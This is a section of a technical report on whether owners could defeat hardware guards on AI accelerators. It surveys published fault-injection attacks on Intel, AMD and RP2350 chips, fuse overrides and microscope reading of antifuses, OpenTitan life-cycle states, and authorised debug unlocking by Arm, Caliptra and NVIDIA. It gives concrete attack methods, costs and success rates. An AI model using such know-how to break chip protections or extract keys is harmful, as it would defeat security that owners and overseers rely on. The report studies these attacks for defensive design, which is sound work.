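Faults can also reveal keys. An RSA public key includes a number N, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. To save time, many programs compute a signature separately for each prime and then combine the two results. For example, if N is 55 (5 × 11), the public exponent is 3 and the message is 2, the correct signature is 18, because 18³ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55. If a fault corrupts only the result for 5, the program might output 29 instead. Dividing 29³ by 55 leaves 24, which is 22 more than the message.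 This difference is a multiple of 11 because the result for 11 was correct, and the largest common factor of 22 and 55 is the secret prime 11. The same calculation works quickly on full-size keys.

### VoltPillager and Intel's regulator bus

*Plundervolt* and similar work lowered the processor's voltage from software to attack Intel's SGX, which protects part of a program from the rest of the machine. Intel responded by disabling software control of the voltage and adding the control's status to SGX's attestation.

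Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues (2020) bypassed that fix with hardware in *VoltPillager*. Intel processors request their voltage from a regulator on the motherboard over a short bus, and the messages on it carry no cryptographic authentication. The researchers opened the case, attached two wires to the bus and sent the regulator their own messages from a device costing about $30. Their main targets were three desktop systems with Core i3 processors.

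Researchers used voltage faults to recover an RSA key from an enclave on a machine where software voltage control was disabled. On another machine, they recovered an AES key from an unmodified sample enclave published by Microsoft, after about two minutes of computation following the fault. They also found that low voltage could briefly delay writes to memory, so that the next instruction read an old value. This delay made an enclave program exceed its own limit on how much memory to overwrite, on a laptop whose voltage they lowered through software.

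Intel replied that opening the case and tampering with the hardware were outside SGX's threat model, and that it would not address the issue further. At the time, cloud companies and researchers widely described SGX as protection against a dishonest cloud provider, which could open the case.

### PMFault and the server management controller

The bus used in VoltPillager connects only the processor and its regulator. Many server regulators also have a second connection for monitoring and tuning, called PMBus, which uses I2C wiring. *PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023) studied a widely used Supermicro server board, the X11SSL-CF, where PMBus was connected to the general SMBus by default, so the BMC could set the processor's voltage.

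The attack needed administrator access to the host's operating system, but no physical access and no BMC password. The BMC accepted modified firmware because the board had no proper signature check. Replacing the firmware wasn't necessary, though, because a standard management function let the host send raw messages to devices on the BMC's buses. The processor stalled when it changed its own voltage over the bus, but the BMC kept running and could restore the voltage afterwards.

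In 253 automated tests over about nine hours, Chen and Oswald caused 194 faults, and 66 of the faulty results gave them the RSA private key from an SGX enclave. They also raised the voltage to nearly twice the processor's specified maximum, which destroyed the chip within seconds. They repeated this on a second, identical processor and then stopped, partly because of the cost.

Two more Supermicro boards of the same generation crashed when the researchers lowered the voltage remotely. On an ASRock board with a different regulator, the researchers could not set a precise voltage, but they could switch off the processor's power in a way that an administrator could not reverse remotely.

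Supermicro acknowledged the problem and said it was investigating fixes for the affected generation. Its next generation already had signed BMC firmware and a filter on bus messages, and the board Chen and Oswald tested from that generation resisted their attacks. Intel found that its own server boards were not vulnerable and did not comment on SGX.

Of these experiments, PMFault is the closest to attacking a guarded accelerator, because the attacker used a management controller that the owner already controls. Chen and Oswald also warn that a graphics card with compromised firmware could change the host processor's voltage, because PCIe cards can share the board's I2C bus. On the X11SSL-CF, a jumper disconnects the card slot from that bus by default.

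### AMD's secure processor

Every AMD EPYC server processor contains a small Arm core, the secure processor, which starts first and checks the firmware that follows. It also holds the keys for SEV, AMD's encryption of virtual machines. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Buhren, Jacob and colleagues attacked this core rather than the programs it protects.

Researchers used a $30 microcontroller board and a $12 flash programmer to attack an AMD processor. They soldered wires to the bus between the processor and its voltage regulators, then replaced AMD's public key in the motherboard's flash memory with their own. The secure processor normally rejects the false key and stops, but a brief voltage drop during the check sometimes made it accept the key. It then ran any firmware the researchers had signed.

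With settings refined for each chip, only 0.129% to 0.197% of attempts worked, but the equipment reset the machine automatically after each failure and made about 1,100 attempts an hour. The average wait for a success was 13.5 minutes on the oldest of the three generations tested and 46.5 minutes on the newest, Zen 3.

The answer to all three of the report's questions is yes for these chips. The researchers loaded their own code, removed the rule that stops the host from decrypting a virtual machine's memory, and extracted secrets from which the chip derives its attestation keys. On Zen 3, they could calculate a valid key for any firmware version, so an update from AMD could not lock them out. They could also use keys from one chip to forge attestation reports and attack remote machines they had never touched. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement. *Insecure Despite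 Proven Updated* (2026) later described a way to extract the same root secret from Zen 3 server processors using only software.

### BadRAM and false memory descriptions

An ordinary memory module carries a small rewritable chip that stores the module's size, speed and configuration. The processor reads this description over an I2C connection when the machine starts. heise online's *BadRAM* reports that the technique is about 30 years old and that manufacturers often implement it insecurely.

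In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) changed a memory module's description to make the module appear larger than it was. For example, if a module with four locations, numbered 0 to 3, is described as having eight, the processor also uses addresses 4 to 7. The module ignores the extra address bit, so address 6 (110 in binary) leads to the same location as address 2 (010). A rule that stops the host from writing to address 2 doesn't stop it from writing to the same location through address 6.

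Encryption didn't prevent the attack. The first version of SGX could detect altered or outdated data in memory, but those checks limited how much memory it could protect. *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* (Wilke, 2025) explains that later designs, including AMD's SEV-SNP, dropped the checks and relied on access rules to keep the host from tampering. By bypassing those rules, the researchers could forge SEV-SNP attestation reports with about $10 of equipment and one-time physical access to the memory module.

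AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, published in December 2024, rates the flaw 5.3 out of 10. It adds that an administrator could change a module's description from software, without physical access, if the module fails to lock it. AMD released firmware that searches for duplicate addresses at start-up on its third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors, and the attestation report now shows whether the search finished and found none. Intel's current SGX and TDX, its equivalent for virtual machines, already had such a search.

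A check at start-up can't detect later changes. In follow-up work described by KU Leuven, the same team put a circuit board costing less than 50 euros between the processor and the memory, which let them create duplicate addresses while the machine was running. AMD says in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it plans no fix for this kind of attack because physical access to the motherboard is outside its threat model.

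### How far this carries over to accelerators

None of the four experiments involved an AI accelerator, and no experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have used a management bus to cause faults in one.

Of these attacks, BadRAM applies least well to accelerators. HBM sits inside the accelerator's package, so an owner has no removable module whose description they could rewrite, and no place to insert the follow-up attack's circuit board. De Meulemeester and colleagues list highly integrated memory as one of two thorough defences, although it is inflexible and limits memory size. An owner could still try a similar attack if the accelerator reads its memory settings from an unsigned file in the board's flash memory. The host also has ordinary memory modules, so a guard that relied on an attestation report from the host's CPU could be vulnerable to BadRAM itself.

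Voltage faults are a more serious concern because accelerators need regulators on the board and, like AMD's processors, have small cores that check signatures at start-up. AMD's secure processor drew power from a different supply line than the main cores, so the researchers could disturb it separately. Whether an owner could do the same to an H100 depends on which regulator feeds its control processors, whether the BMC or HMC can command that regulator, and how low a voltage setting it accepts. NVIDIA does not appear to have published these details.

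NVIDIA lists fault-injection countermeasures among Hopper's features, so there is reason to expect more resistance than the older CPUs showed, but the listing doesn't establish which faults they stop. Buhren and colleagues point to an NVIDIA patent in which circuits on one supply line monitor the voltage of another and raise an alarm. They call the idea promising but warn that some disturbances might cause a fault without triggering the alarm. The patent also doesn't establish that any NVIDIA product contains these circuits.

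The link keys may be harder to steal this way than the keys in VoltPillager. VoltPillager recovered an AES key from a correct and a faulty encryption of the same input, which it could get because the sample enclave would encrypt an input repeatedly. AES-GCM uses a new counter value for every block, so an attacker would not normally get such a pair. The accelerator's attestation key is a more worrying target because, if a guard accepted reports from any genuine H100, an owner could extract the key from one spare board and use it everywhere. Pairing each guard with a particular accelerator would force the owner to repeat the attack on every machine.

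### Limits, monitors and repeated checks

Chen and Oswald recommend regulators with a voltage limit fixed in the hardware. The regulator on the Supermicro board could require a passcode for changes, but the passcode had only 16 bits, so an attacker could try all 65,536 possibilities. A fixed upper limit would prevent someone from destroying the chip with excess voltage, but the regulator would have to be replaced. It would do much less to prevent faults, because Chen and Oswald's processor miscalculated at a voltage within its permitted range that was too low only for its clock speed at the time. A minimum voltage high enough to prevent this would stop the processor from saving power by lowering its voltage when it slows down.

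A filter on the bus can block dangerous commands, but it may also block legitimate tuning. Neither a filter nor encrypted regulator messages would stop an owner with physical access to the board, because they could replace the regulator and supply the voltage directly.

The chip can instead measure its own supply voltage. Intel processors already had sensors for this, but Chen and colleagues considered their rate of about 1,000 readings a second too slow to catch a short drop. Smartcards have dedicated detectors, and Intel has described continuous voltage monitoring for critical parts of its systems. A clock monitor detects a related attack, speeding up the clock, which gives the gates less time to finish instead of slowing them. These circuits take up space on the die and need careful calibration. If an alarm wipes the guard's keys, a false alarm could put a working accelerator out of service.

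Repeating a check adds less overhead, since a small piece of start-up code needs only a few more instructions. Chen and colleagues found it very unlikely that the same fault would occur twice in nearby instructions. Protecting a large program this way by hand would take excessive effort, but a compiler could add the repeats automatically.

The Zen 3 results give a rough idea of the benefit. If each check fails independently with a probability of 0.129% and the attacker still makes 1,100 attempts an hour, defeating two checks in one start would take about 600,000 attempts, or 23 days. Defeating three would take about 48 years. These figures are optimistic for the defender, because real faults may not be independent and an attacker may get better at timing them. Even 23 days is not much protection against an owner who has the board for years, so the chip would need more checks or a limit on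 failed starts that a reset can't clear.

Putting the regulator inside the secure enclosure keeps the owner from attaching wires to it. That makes the enclosure larger, and a technician would have to open it to replace a failed regulator. Power still has to enter from outside, where the owner can disturb it, so the chip would need its own monitor. Building the regulator into the processor package, as Intel did in its fourth-generation processors, also leaves the incoming power exposed.

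The enclosure also wouldn't have stopped PMFault, which worked without attaching any wires. If the BMC stays outside the enclosure and its bus still reaches the regulator inside, the owner can send the same commands. Operators need the regulator's readings, but the guard could collect them inside the enclosure and send out only the numbers, with no path for commands to come in.

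## Fuses that store keys and lock settings

Fuses can record whether a chip's debug port is enabled, which key must sign its firmware and what identity it uses in attestation reports. They keep these values without power, and a firmware update can't erase them. But the chip has to read its fuses each time it starts, so an attacker who can disturb that reading may get past a lock without changing the fuse.

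### How a fuse stores a bit

An eFuse is a thin strip of conductor that starts out connected. To program it, the chip sends a large current through the strip. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, describe a common type in which the current pushes the strip's metallic top layer towards one end. In one published design, this raises the resistance from about 150 ohms to more than 3,000.

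An antifuse starts as two conductors separated by an insulator. A high voltage punches a permanent conducting path through the insulator. Modern antifuses use the same insulating film as ordinary transistors, so they need no extra manufacturing steps. This film can be as thin as a nanometre.

A blank bit usually reads as 0 and a programmed bit as 1. The chip normally can't undo a programmed bit because it can't move the metal back or repair the insulator, so later programming can only turn more 0s into 1s.

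### From the factory to the registers

A lock setting goes through four steps before it closes anything. The table gives the weak points at each step.

| Step | What happens | What an attacker might do |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | The factory writes keys and settings, then blocks further writing to most of them | Copy a key at the factory, or later program any bits that are still writable |
| Sensing | At power-on, a circuit measures each fuse and decides whether it is a 0 or a 1 | Disturb the circuit so that it misreads the fuse |
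| Copying | The chip stores the results in registers, so that its hardware can use many settings at once | Read a key from the registers, for example through a scan chain, or flip a bit in them |
| Control | The registers switch debug and test functions on or off, and start-up code checks its settings | Disturb the control signal, or make the processor skip the check |

OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, has unusually detailed public documentation of these steps. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for its fuse controller, the chip starts with safe default settings and keeps them until it has read and checked the fuses. A setting that restricts access defaults to "no access", so access stays blocked if the reading fails.

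After start-up, the controller recalculates a fingerprint of the register values at irregular intervals and compares it with a stored one. It also rereads the fuses to confirm that they still match the registers. If either check fails, the controller returns all its outputs to their defaults and raises an alarm.

The registers normally load only once per power cycle, so a newly programmed lock has no effect until the next one. An inspector who checked only the fuse memory could find the lock set while the chip's debug port was still open.

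### Reading, programming and overriding fuses

Reading a chip's fuses helps an attacker only if the fuses hold secrets. A chip needs only a public key or its hash to check firmware signatures, and neither lets an attacker sign new firmware. A private identity key is much more valuable, because anyone who has it can impersonate the chip.

Programming a fuse is irreversible, so designers usually make the programmed state the locked one. The factory can then test a blank chip with everything open and permanently close the test functions afterward. If a programmed bit meant "open" instead, anyone who gained the ability to write fuses could unlock the chip.

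With this choice, a fault that makes every fuse read as 0 could make a locked chip look new. OpenTitan therefore recommends that all 0s and all 1s both stand for an invalid or inactive setting wherever possible.

Further programming can still weaken a chip. If the chip has a blank slot for another signing key, an attacker who filled it with their own key could sign their own firmware. If a secret key is unreadable but still writable, setting all its remaining 0s to 1s would replace it with a key that the attacker knows. Programming more bits can also put some chips into a repair state that reopens debugging.

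Write access to fuses can also be used to disable a chip. OpenTitan has slots for eight firmware-signing keys, and each slot can change from blank to enabled to disabled. The bits that record these changes stay writable so that the manufacturer can disable a key after sale. OpenTitan's documentation requires early start-up code to block write access before the owner's software runs, because malicious software could otherwise disable the chip.

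Later programming can also conflict with error-correcting codes, which add check bits to detect and repair misread data. When a data bit changes from 0 to 1, some check bits may need to change from 1 to 0, which fuses cannot do. The open-hardware group CHIPS Alliance, which develops the Caliptra design for security blocks in data-centre chips, warns that the check will probably fail after someone programs two bits separately. For version counters and revocation lists, which manufacturers need to update over time, it recommends storing redundant copies instead of using error-correcting codes.

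Overriding a fuse makes the chip behave as if the fuse held a different value, without changing the fuse itself. Checking the fuses afterwards wouldn't reveal the attack, because they still hold the correct settings. An override may last only until the next restart, but that can be long enough to copy a key or run unauthorised firmware.

### What the H100's fuses hold

Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list three kinds of security setting in the H100's fuses: debug enablement, revocation of old microcode, and confidential-computing features. The chip includes measurements of these fuses in its attestation report.

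NVIDIA therefore uses fuses to control at least some debug access. The talk doesn't give the fuse values on a shipped H100, so the fuses might close JTAG completely or leave NVIDIA a way to reopen it. The attestation report contains a separate measurement of the debug interfaces' state at start-up, which suggests that firmware can change that state, perhaps within limits set by the fuses.

The revocation fuses are meant to stop the chip from running firmware that NVIDIA no longer trusts. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe the fuse settings as part of manufacturing, but vendors often find firmware flaws after selling a chip. If the H100 records new revocations in fuses, some of those fuses must stay writable after the chip is sold. Their talk doesn't explain who or what could write to them.

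The confidential-computing fuses appear to determine which confidential features the chip has. The mode for the next start is stored in the rewritable EEPROM, not in these fuses. A guard designer might want a fuse that permanently keeps confidential mode on, so that an owner could not switch it off through the BMC. NVIDIA has not described such a fuse.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* explains that the H100 signs attestation reports with a key it derives from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. A separate identity key, stored in the fuses, signs the certificate for this attestation key. If someone changed the measured firmware, the chip would derive a different attestation key.

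According to the same paper, only one of the GPU's security processors, SEC2, can read the identity key. That would keep the key from a debugger attached to another processor, but an attacker running code on SEC2 might still be able to use it. These details are uncertain because the researchers inferred SEC2's role from patents and driver messages, and Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud attribute attestation to a different processor.

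### The RP2350 hacking challenge

The most useful public tests of fuse locks are those of the RP2350, a microcontroller that Raspberry Pi released in August 2024 and that costs about a dollar. The chip stores its security settings in antifuses and has circuits meant to detect voltage faults.

Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person who could extract a secret from a locked chip's fuses. Nobody succeeded in the first month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, published in January 2025, announced four successful entries, and the company paid $20,000 for each. It also described a fifth attack, by the security company Hextree, which Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip.

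*Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) later described all five attacks together. The target chips held a 128-bit secret and the fingerprint of a public key, and accepted only firmware signed with the matching private key. All five attacks needed physical access.

| Attacker | Access needed | Result | Raspberry Pi's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Control of the fuse memory's power supply | Restored debug access and disabled processor cores, then read the secret | Revised chip |
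| Marius Muench | Control of the chip's supply voltage and a USB connection | Ran unsigned code that could read the secret | Optional fuse setting, then revised chip |
| Kévin Courdesses | A laser aimed at the back of the exposed die | Got unsigned firmware past the signature check | Revised chip |
| Hextree | Electromagnetic pulses from a coil above the chip | Stopped the chip from locking part of its fuse memory | Optional fuse settings, then revised chip |
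| IOActive | An ion-beam microscope and an opened chip | Read stored bits in combined pairs | Advice on storing secrets, but no change to the fuse memory |

Cullen's attack is the clearest example of overriding a permanent debug lock. At start-up, the RP2350 reads its security settings from the fuses, along with a known test value. The chip treats a wrong test value as a sign that something has disturbed the reading.

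But when the fuse memory lost power, it could keep returning the last value it had read. Cullen interrupted the power so that the chip received the test value in place of its real settings. The check passed because the test value was correct, and the same value, read as security settings, happened to allow debugging. The fuses that disabled debugging were still programmed, but they had no effect until the next normal start.

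The attacks by Muench and Courdesses overrode fuses at a later step. The chip still had the correct key fingerprint, but a fault made it either jump to unsigned code or check data other than the firmware it was about to run. Hextree needed two faults during the same start-up to keep part of the fuse memory unlocked. It could then read and write that part, despite settings that prohibited both.

Raspberry Pi's fault detectors caught many voltage disturbances, but Hextree found that they missed enough to make attacks practical. Muench and colleagues also point out that the detectors measure conditions only at certain places on the die, so a localised electromagnetic pulse may not trigger them. Raspberry Pi lowered its estimates of how well the detectors work and how hard it is to cause several faults reliably.

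Customers could block two of the attacks by programming more fuses. Blocking Muench's attack meant disabling a restart feature that many products don't need. Blocking Hextree's meant disabling the USB start-up software and firmware updates over USB. A manufacturer can therefore use fuses that stay writable after sale to fix a problem, though an attacker can also use them to cause one.

Nearly a year after the launch, Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* announced a revised chip that fixed the flaws behind four of the attacks. The company altered the chip's wiring layers to change the start-up code and the circuits around the fuse memory. It stopped making the original version and withdrew unsold stock, but it can't rewire the chips that customers already have.

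For a guard designer, a programmed debug fuse isn't proof that the port will stay closed. The RP2350 had defences against faults, and a few outsiders defeated them within five months. These results don't show that an H100's debug lock would fail. NVIDIA claims fault protection for the H100 too, and each ruined test chip would cost far more.

### Reading fuse memory with a microscope

Older kinds of fuse are fairly easy to read from an opened chip. Laser-cut fuses are visible through an ordinary microscope. Changes in eFuses usually show up under an electron microscope once the layers above them are removed.

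Antifuses had a much better reputation because the conducting path through their insulator is too small to see with an ordinary electron microscope. A more powerful type can show it, but the laboratory must cut a separate sample for each bit or short row of bits. Zonenberg and colleagues received a quote of slightly over $3,000 per sample and estimated that reading a 256-bit key this way would cost more than half a million dollars. One supplier claimed that physical attacks could not detect the state of its antifuses.

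The IOActive team opened an RP2350, removed the wiring above the fuses and scanned the exposed contacts with a beam of positively charged ions. This let the team identify programmed antifuses without looking for the damage itself. Their contacts looked bright because the charge could leak away through the broken insulator, while the contacts of blank antifuses built up charge and looked dark.

In the RP2350, two neighbouring antifuses share each contact. A bright contact shows that at least one of them is programmed, but not which one. If the antifuses on one side hold the key 1011 and the other side is blank, the microscope shows 1011, which is the whole key. If the other side holds 0110, it shows 1111. The researchers expect many real products to store a key next to blank antifuses. They suggested several ways to read the two sides separately but had not yet made them work.

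As a partial defence, a manufacturer can program each pair with opposite values, storing a 1 as 10 and a 0 as 01, so that every contact looks bright. This works on existing chips that still have blank fuses, but it would fail if someone learned to read the two sides of a pair separately.

The researchers needed two test chips and about three days to work out how the memory was arranged. After that, an attacker would need only one target chip, a day of preparation and a few hours at the microscope. A suitable microscope costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university may rent one with an operator for about $400 an hour, or $2,000 for five hours.

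The attack destroys the chip and doesn't change which firmware other chips accept, so someone who wants to run unauthorised firmware on thousands of accelerators gains little from reading a public key. A private identity key is a better target because the attacker can still use it after the chip is destroyed.

Zonenberg and colleagues tested their method of reading antifuses on one design, made on a 40-nanometre process. They expect it to work on many other antifuses, but the H100 has much smaller features and NVIDIA has not said what type of fuse it uses. The experiment therefore weakens the general claim that antifuses are unreadable, but it does not show how hard an H100's fuses would be to read.

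The researchers recommend encrypting stored secrets with a circuit that is hard to find among the chip's other logic. OpenTitan similarly scrambles secret fuses with a key built into the chip's circuits. All chips of the same design share this key, so a laboratory that recovered it from one chip could unscramble fuse readings from the others.

### OpenTitan's life-cycle states

If a single fuse stores the "debug off" setting, misreading that one bit can turn debug back on. OpenTitan instead records its life-cycle state in 320 bits, which makes it much harder to change one valid state into another, whether by accident or by attack.

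OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* defines what a chip can do in each state. A new chip can do almost nothing until the manufacturer supplies a secret code. It then moves through test states, in which the processor, debugging and factory tests all work. The chip can't receive its most important secret keys in these states, so they can't leak through a scan chain during testing. In the production state, the processor runs but debugging and factory tests are off.

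The state consists of 20 words of 16 bits each. Once a chip has left the blank state, each word has one of two values, called A and B. Every 1 in A is also a 1 in B, and B has some extra 1s. In a shortened example, A might be 0100 and B 1101. The chip can change A to B by programming two more bits, but it can't change B back to A.

OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the life-cycle controller gives the full pattern for each state. The last five words of each pattern are enough to show how the later states work.

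| State | Last five words | What works |
|---|---|---|
| Development | B A A A A | Processor and debugging |
| Production | A B A A A | Processor |
| Final production | A A B A A | Processor, with no return for repair |
| Repair | B B A B B | Processor, debugging and factory tests |
| Scrap | B B B B B | Nothing except reading the state |

A production chip can enter the repair state by changing the first, fourth and fifth of these words from A to B. It can't enter the development state, because its second word would have to change from B back to A. A chip in final production can't enter the repair state, because its third word is already B. Any chip can enter the scrap state.

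Any pattern outside the official list counts as invalid and disables the chip. If a fault made every fuse read as 0, the chip would appear blank, and a blank OpenTitan chip can't run its processor. To make a production chip look like a development chip, a fault would have to change two words to exactly the right values without changing the other 18.

The controller reads the state three times, the last time in reverse order, before releasing it to the rest of the chip. The signal that then enables debugging has four bits, and only one of the 16 combinations means "on". A random disturbance would have a 1 in 16 chance of producing that combination, compared with 1 in 2 for a single wire. An attacker who could control individual bits would have much better odds.

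A manufacturer that chooses the final production state can no longer reopen a faulty chip for diagnosis. In the ordinary production state, a code unique to each chip allows entry to the repair state, and from there the chip can move only to the scrap state. The hardware erases the owner's stored data before the chip enters the repair state. It also includes the life-cycle state in its key calculations, so a chip in repair can't recreate the keys it used in production.

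That last feature would help a guard. An accelerator in repair would have an open debug port, but as long as the key calculation worked correctly, it couldn't sign attestation reports with its old production key. The guard could therefore reject it without inspecting the port.

OpenTitan's *Life Cycle Controller Technical Specification* reports that the project's Earl Grey chip implements this controller in working silicon. The fuse memory is still proprietary, according to the documentation of Open Se Cura, another open chip project. Outsiders can therefore inspect how the controller interprets the fuses, but not necessarily how the fuses themselves work.

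Caliptra uses similar states and is more relevant to accelerators because it is meant for data-centre chips. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* limits JTAG in the production state to the life-cycle controller, but adds a state in which an authorised user can debug a production chip. OpenTitan rejected temporary debugging in production as too dangerous, because someone could take over the chip without its processor detecting it.

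### Antifuses that disable an accelerator

The flexHEG proposal would use antifuses to permanently disable an accelerator after tampering. Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading thousands or millions of them throughout the chip and designing the chip to work only if they hold a particular pattern. If the enclosure's sensors detected an intrusion, the guard would program the antifuses to change that pattern.

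The large number of antifuses matters because an attacker may be able to override a single one. If one circuit read all the antifuses at start-up and sent a single "chip intact" signal, an attacker could target that circuit, much as Cullen targeted the RP2350's fuse reading. The attacker would have to repair or bypass the antifuses separately if many parts of the accelerator each depended directly on nearby ones. An ion-beam machine can alter individual connections on a chip, but doing so thousands of times on every accelerator would be extremely expensive.

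The chip would also have to program the antifuses before the attacker could stop it. Suppose, for illustration, that each one takes 10 microseconds. Programming a million of them one at a time would take 10 seconds. Petrie and Aarne say that some attacks require a response closer to a millisecond, which would leave time for only 100. The chip would therefore need to program many antifuses at once, using stored energy in case the attacker cut the power first.

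A false alarm would do permanent damage. An intruder who gained control of the circuit that triggers the antifuses could also destroy a data centre's accelerators. Requiring several sensors to agree would reduce both risks, but it would also give an attacker a chance to disable the sensors before enough of them responded.

Manufacturers would have to build these antifuses into the accelerator, so they can't protect existing chips. For those, Petrie and Aarne suggest charging large capacitors during normal operation and discharging them into critical parts of the chip after tampering. This requires no change to the die, but the capacitors and their wiring would sit outside it, where an attacker who got through the enclosure could try to disconnect them before they discharge. A more experimental option is a small amount of nanothermite on the chip's surface, which an electrical pulse would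 ignite to destroy the circuits with heat.

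## Authorised debug unlocking and who holds the keys

Makers that close a chip's debug port often keep a way to reopen it. The chip accepts a credential, usually a small, digitally signed file, and switches some debug functions back on. The port's security therefore depends partly on who can produce that signature.

### Why makers want a way back in

A chip can pass its factory tests and fail a year later in a customer's machine. When the customer returns it, engineers have to find out whether it has a random defect or a design error that thousands of other chips share. The firmware's error logs may not be enough, especially if the firmware itself failed, so engineers want to examine the chip's registers and flip-flops directly.

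Some faults appear only in the original machine, with its own power supply and workload, and disappear in the laboratory. Silicon Labs' *AN1428*, a guide to a wireless chip, describes an unlock function for debugging devices in the field. Arm designs processors that other companies build into their chips. Its general specification for unlocking, *Authenticated Debug Access Control* (2022), also covers extracting logs and recovering "bricked" devices, which no longer work.

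The people running a guard scheme would need this access too. If accelerators began failing their attestation checks, someone would have to find out whether the owners were tampering with them or the chips were faulty. Guard designers can at least plan for a documented unlock, whereas a maker that gave it up might be tempted to keep an undocumented one, like the hidden functions that researchers found in the ProASIC3.

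### Unlocking a chip step by step

A fixed password would be simpler, but anyone who recorded it could use it again. A challenge-and-response unlock prevents this by making the chip ask for a different answer each time. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) describes the process for a chip in its production state:

1. Someone with physical access sets a pin that signals an intention to debug, then starts the chip. The hardware erases Caliptra's secrets before it opens any debug interface.
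2. The engineer's computer requests a debug level. There are eight by default.
3. The chip replies with its 32-byte identifier and a fresh 48-byte random number, called the challenge.
4. The holder of the private keys for that level signs the reply.
5. The engineer's computer sends the chip a token, which contains the identifier, the level, the challenge, two public keys and two signatures.
6. The chip hashes the public keys and compares the result with the hash stored in its fuses for that level. If they match, it uses the keys to check the signatures.
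7. If the signatures are valid, the chip switches on the signal for that level, and its other circuits determine which functions open.

The identifier ties a token to one chip, and the challenge prevents the token from being reused. Storing a hash of the two public keys saves fuses, because the keys take up 2,688 bytes and the hash only 48. The two signatures rely on different mathematics, so a forger would have to break both, and one is meant to withstand quantum computers.

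The challenge has to be unpredictable. Arm prefers a cryptographically random number but allows weaker ones. Suppose a chip's challenge had only 16 random bits, and the chip's owner had kept one valid token from an earlier repair. The owner could request challenges until the one matching that token came up again, which would take 65,536 attempts on average. This would take about 60 hours at 1,100 attempts an hour, the rate that researchers reached against AMD's secure processor.

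An unlock should also expire. In Arm's specification, a chip in its secured state should lock again whenever it loses power and restarts. It may stay unlocked through a warm reset, which restarts the chip without cutting power, so that engineers can debug start-up. The microcontrollers described in Silicon Labs' *Debug Unlock* stay unlocked until the next power-on or pin reset.

### Limiting what a token can open

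Under Arm's specification, a maker can delegate some of its authority to unlock debug access. It keeps its most sensitive signing key on a computer with no network connection and uses it to sign certificates for other keys, such as a repair centre's. The repair centre can then sign certificates for its technicians. A certificate can restrict its holder to one life-cycle state, one family of chips or a single chip.

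Certificates also carry permission bits. The chip grants a permission only if the token requests it and every certificate in the chain allows it. Suppose four bits stand, in order, for reading logs, halting the processor, reading memory and running scan tests. If the maker's certificate allows 1111, the repair centre's 1110 and the technician's 1100, a token that requests 0110 gets 0100, so the technician can halt the processor but can't read memory.

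This helps a guard limit what repair staff can do, but it doesn't limit the maker, who can sign a certificate that allows everything.

Arm's security analysis covers only attacks on the connection between the debugger and the chip. It assumes that both ends are trustworthy and that the debugger's side stores its credentials securely, for example on a smart card. The specification leaves chip designers to ensure that the debug circuits enforce the authentication result. The analysis therefore doesn't cover theft of a signing key or fault attacks that make the chip skip the signature check, like those on the RP2350.

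### What NVIDIA's debug tokens open

NVIDIA uses debug tokens on its GB200 systems, which combine Blackwell GPUs with Grace CPUs. NVIDIA's *Operational Security Requirements* states that after using a token on a compute tray, which holds both kinds of processor, the operator must remove the token and factory-reset the storage of the BMC, the HMC and the CPU. The reset includes the flash memory of both Grace modules.

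The instruction suggests that a debug session can leave something behind in that storage, such as changed settings or sensitive logs, although NVIDIA doesn't give its reason. NVIDIA also doesn't identify which components the token unlocks. The GPU is not on the list of things to reset, but the list covers only storage that needs cleaning, so the omission doesn't show whether the token unlocks the GPU.

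According to NVIDIA's manual for the GB200 switch tray, which carries NVLink traffic between GPUs, an administrator downloads token requests from the tray's BMC. Someone then bundles them with debug firmware and has the bundle signed on a separate server, which NVIDIA describes as a manual process. The administrator installs the signed bundle and can check its status through the BMC. NVIDIA's *User Interface Redfish Commands*, from a later edition of the manual, includes a sample message in which erasing a token is part of an ordinary firmware update.

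In the manual's example, the requests come from five external roots of trust, which are security chips that protect the BMC, an FPGA, the tray's CPU and two NVSwitch chips. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* explains that each chip measures the firmware of the component it protects. The tokens therefore appear to let these components run debug firmware, but the manual doesn't describe what that firmware can do.

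Debug firmware on an NVSwitch chip could matter to a guard even if the GPUs stayed locked. The switch handles plaintext unless the GPUs encrypt their traffic end to end, in which case it can only count, delay or drop that traffic.

NVIDIA's *mlxtokengenerator* creates tokens for switches, network adapters and LinkX cables. It can prepare tokens for every suitable device it finds on a machine, and a companion tool matches the signed tokens to the devices and installs them. Network adapters matter because Petrie and Aarne's preferred retrofit puts the guard inside one. If the same kind of token could load debug firmware onto that adapter, NVIDIA could replace the guard's software without opening any accelerator.

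| NVIDIA documentation | Components named | Documented effect of the token | Does it name a GPU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 compute tray instructions | BMC, HMC and CPU, as storage to reset afterwards | Not stated | No |
| GB200 switch tray manual | Roots of trust for the BMC, FPGA, CPU and two NVSwitch chips | Installed together with signed debug firmware | No |
| Token tool for networking | Switches, network adapters and cables | Some tokens include debug firmware | No |

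NVIDIA may well have a way to unlock its GPUs for its own engineers, since the H100's fuses control some debug access. Public documents don't establish that a debug token does this. The answer may be in the GB200's firmware specification, but NVIDIA lists it only by its number on the partner portal.

### Caliptra's unlocks and the chip's secrets

Caliptra has a simpler unlock for chips still in the manufacturing state. The engineer sends a secret token, and the chip hashes it and compares the result with a value in its fuses. The chip issues no challenge, so anyone who recorded the token could reuse it on that chip until it left the manufacturing state. CHIPS Alliance accepts this because the unlocking takes place in an authorised facility.

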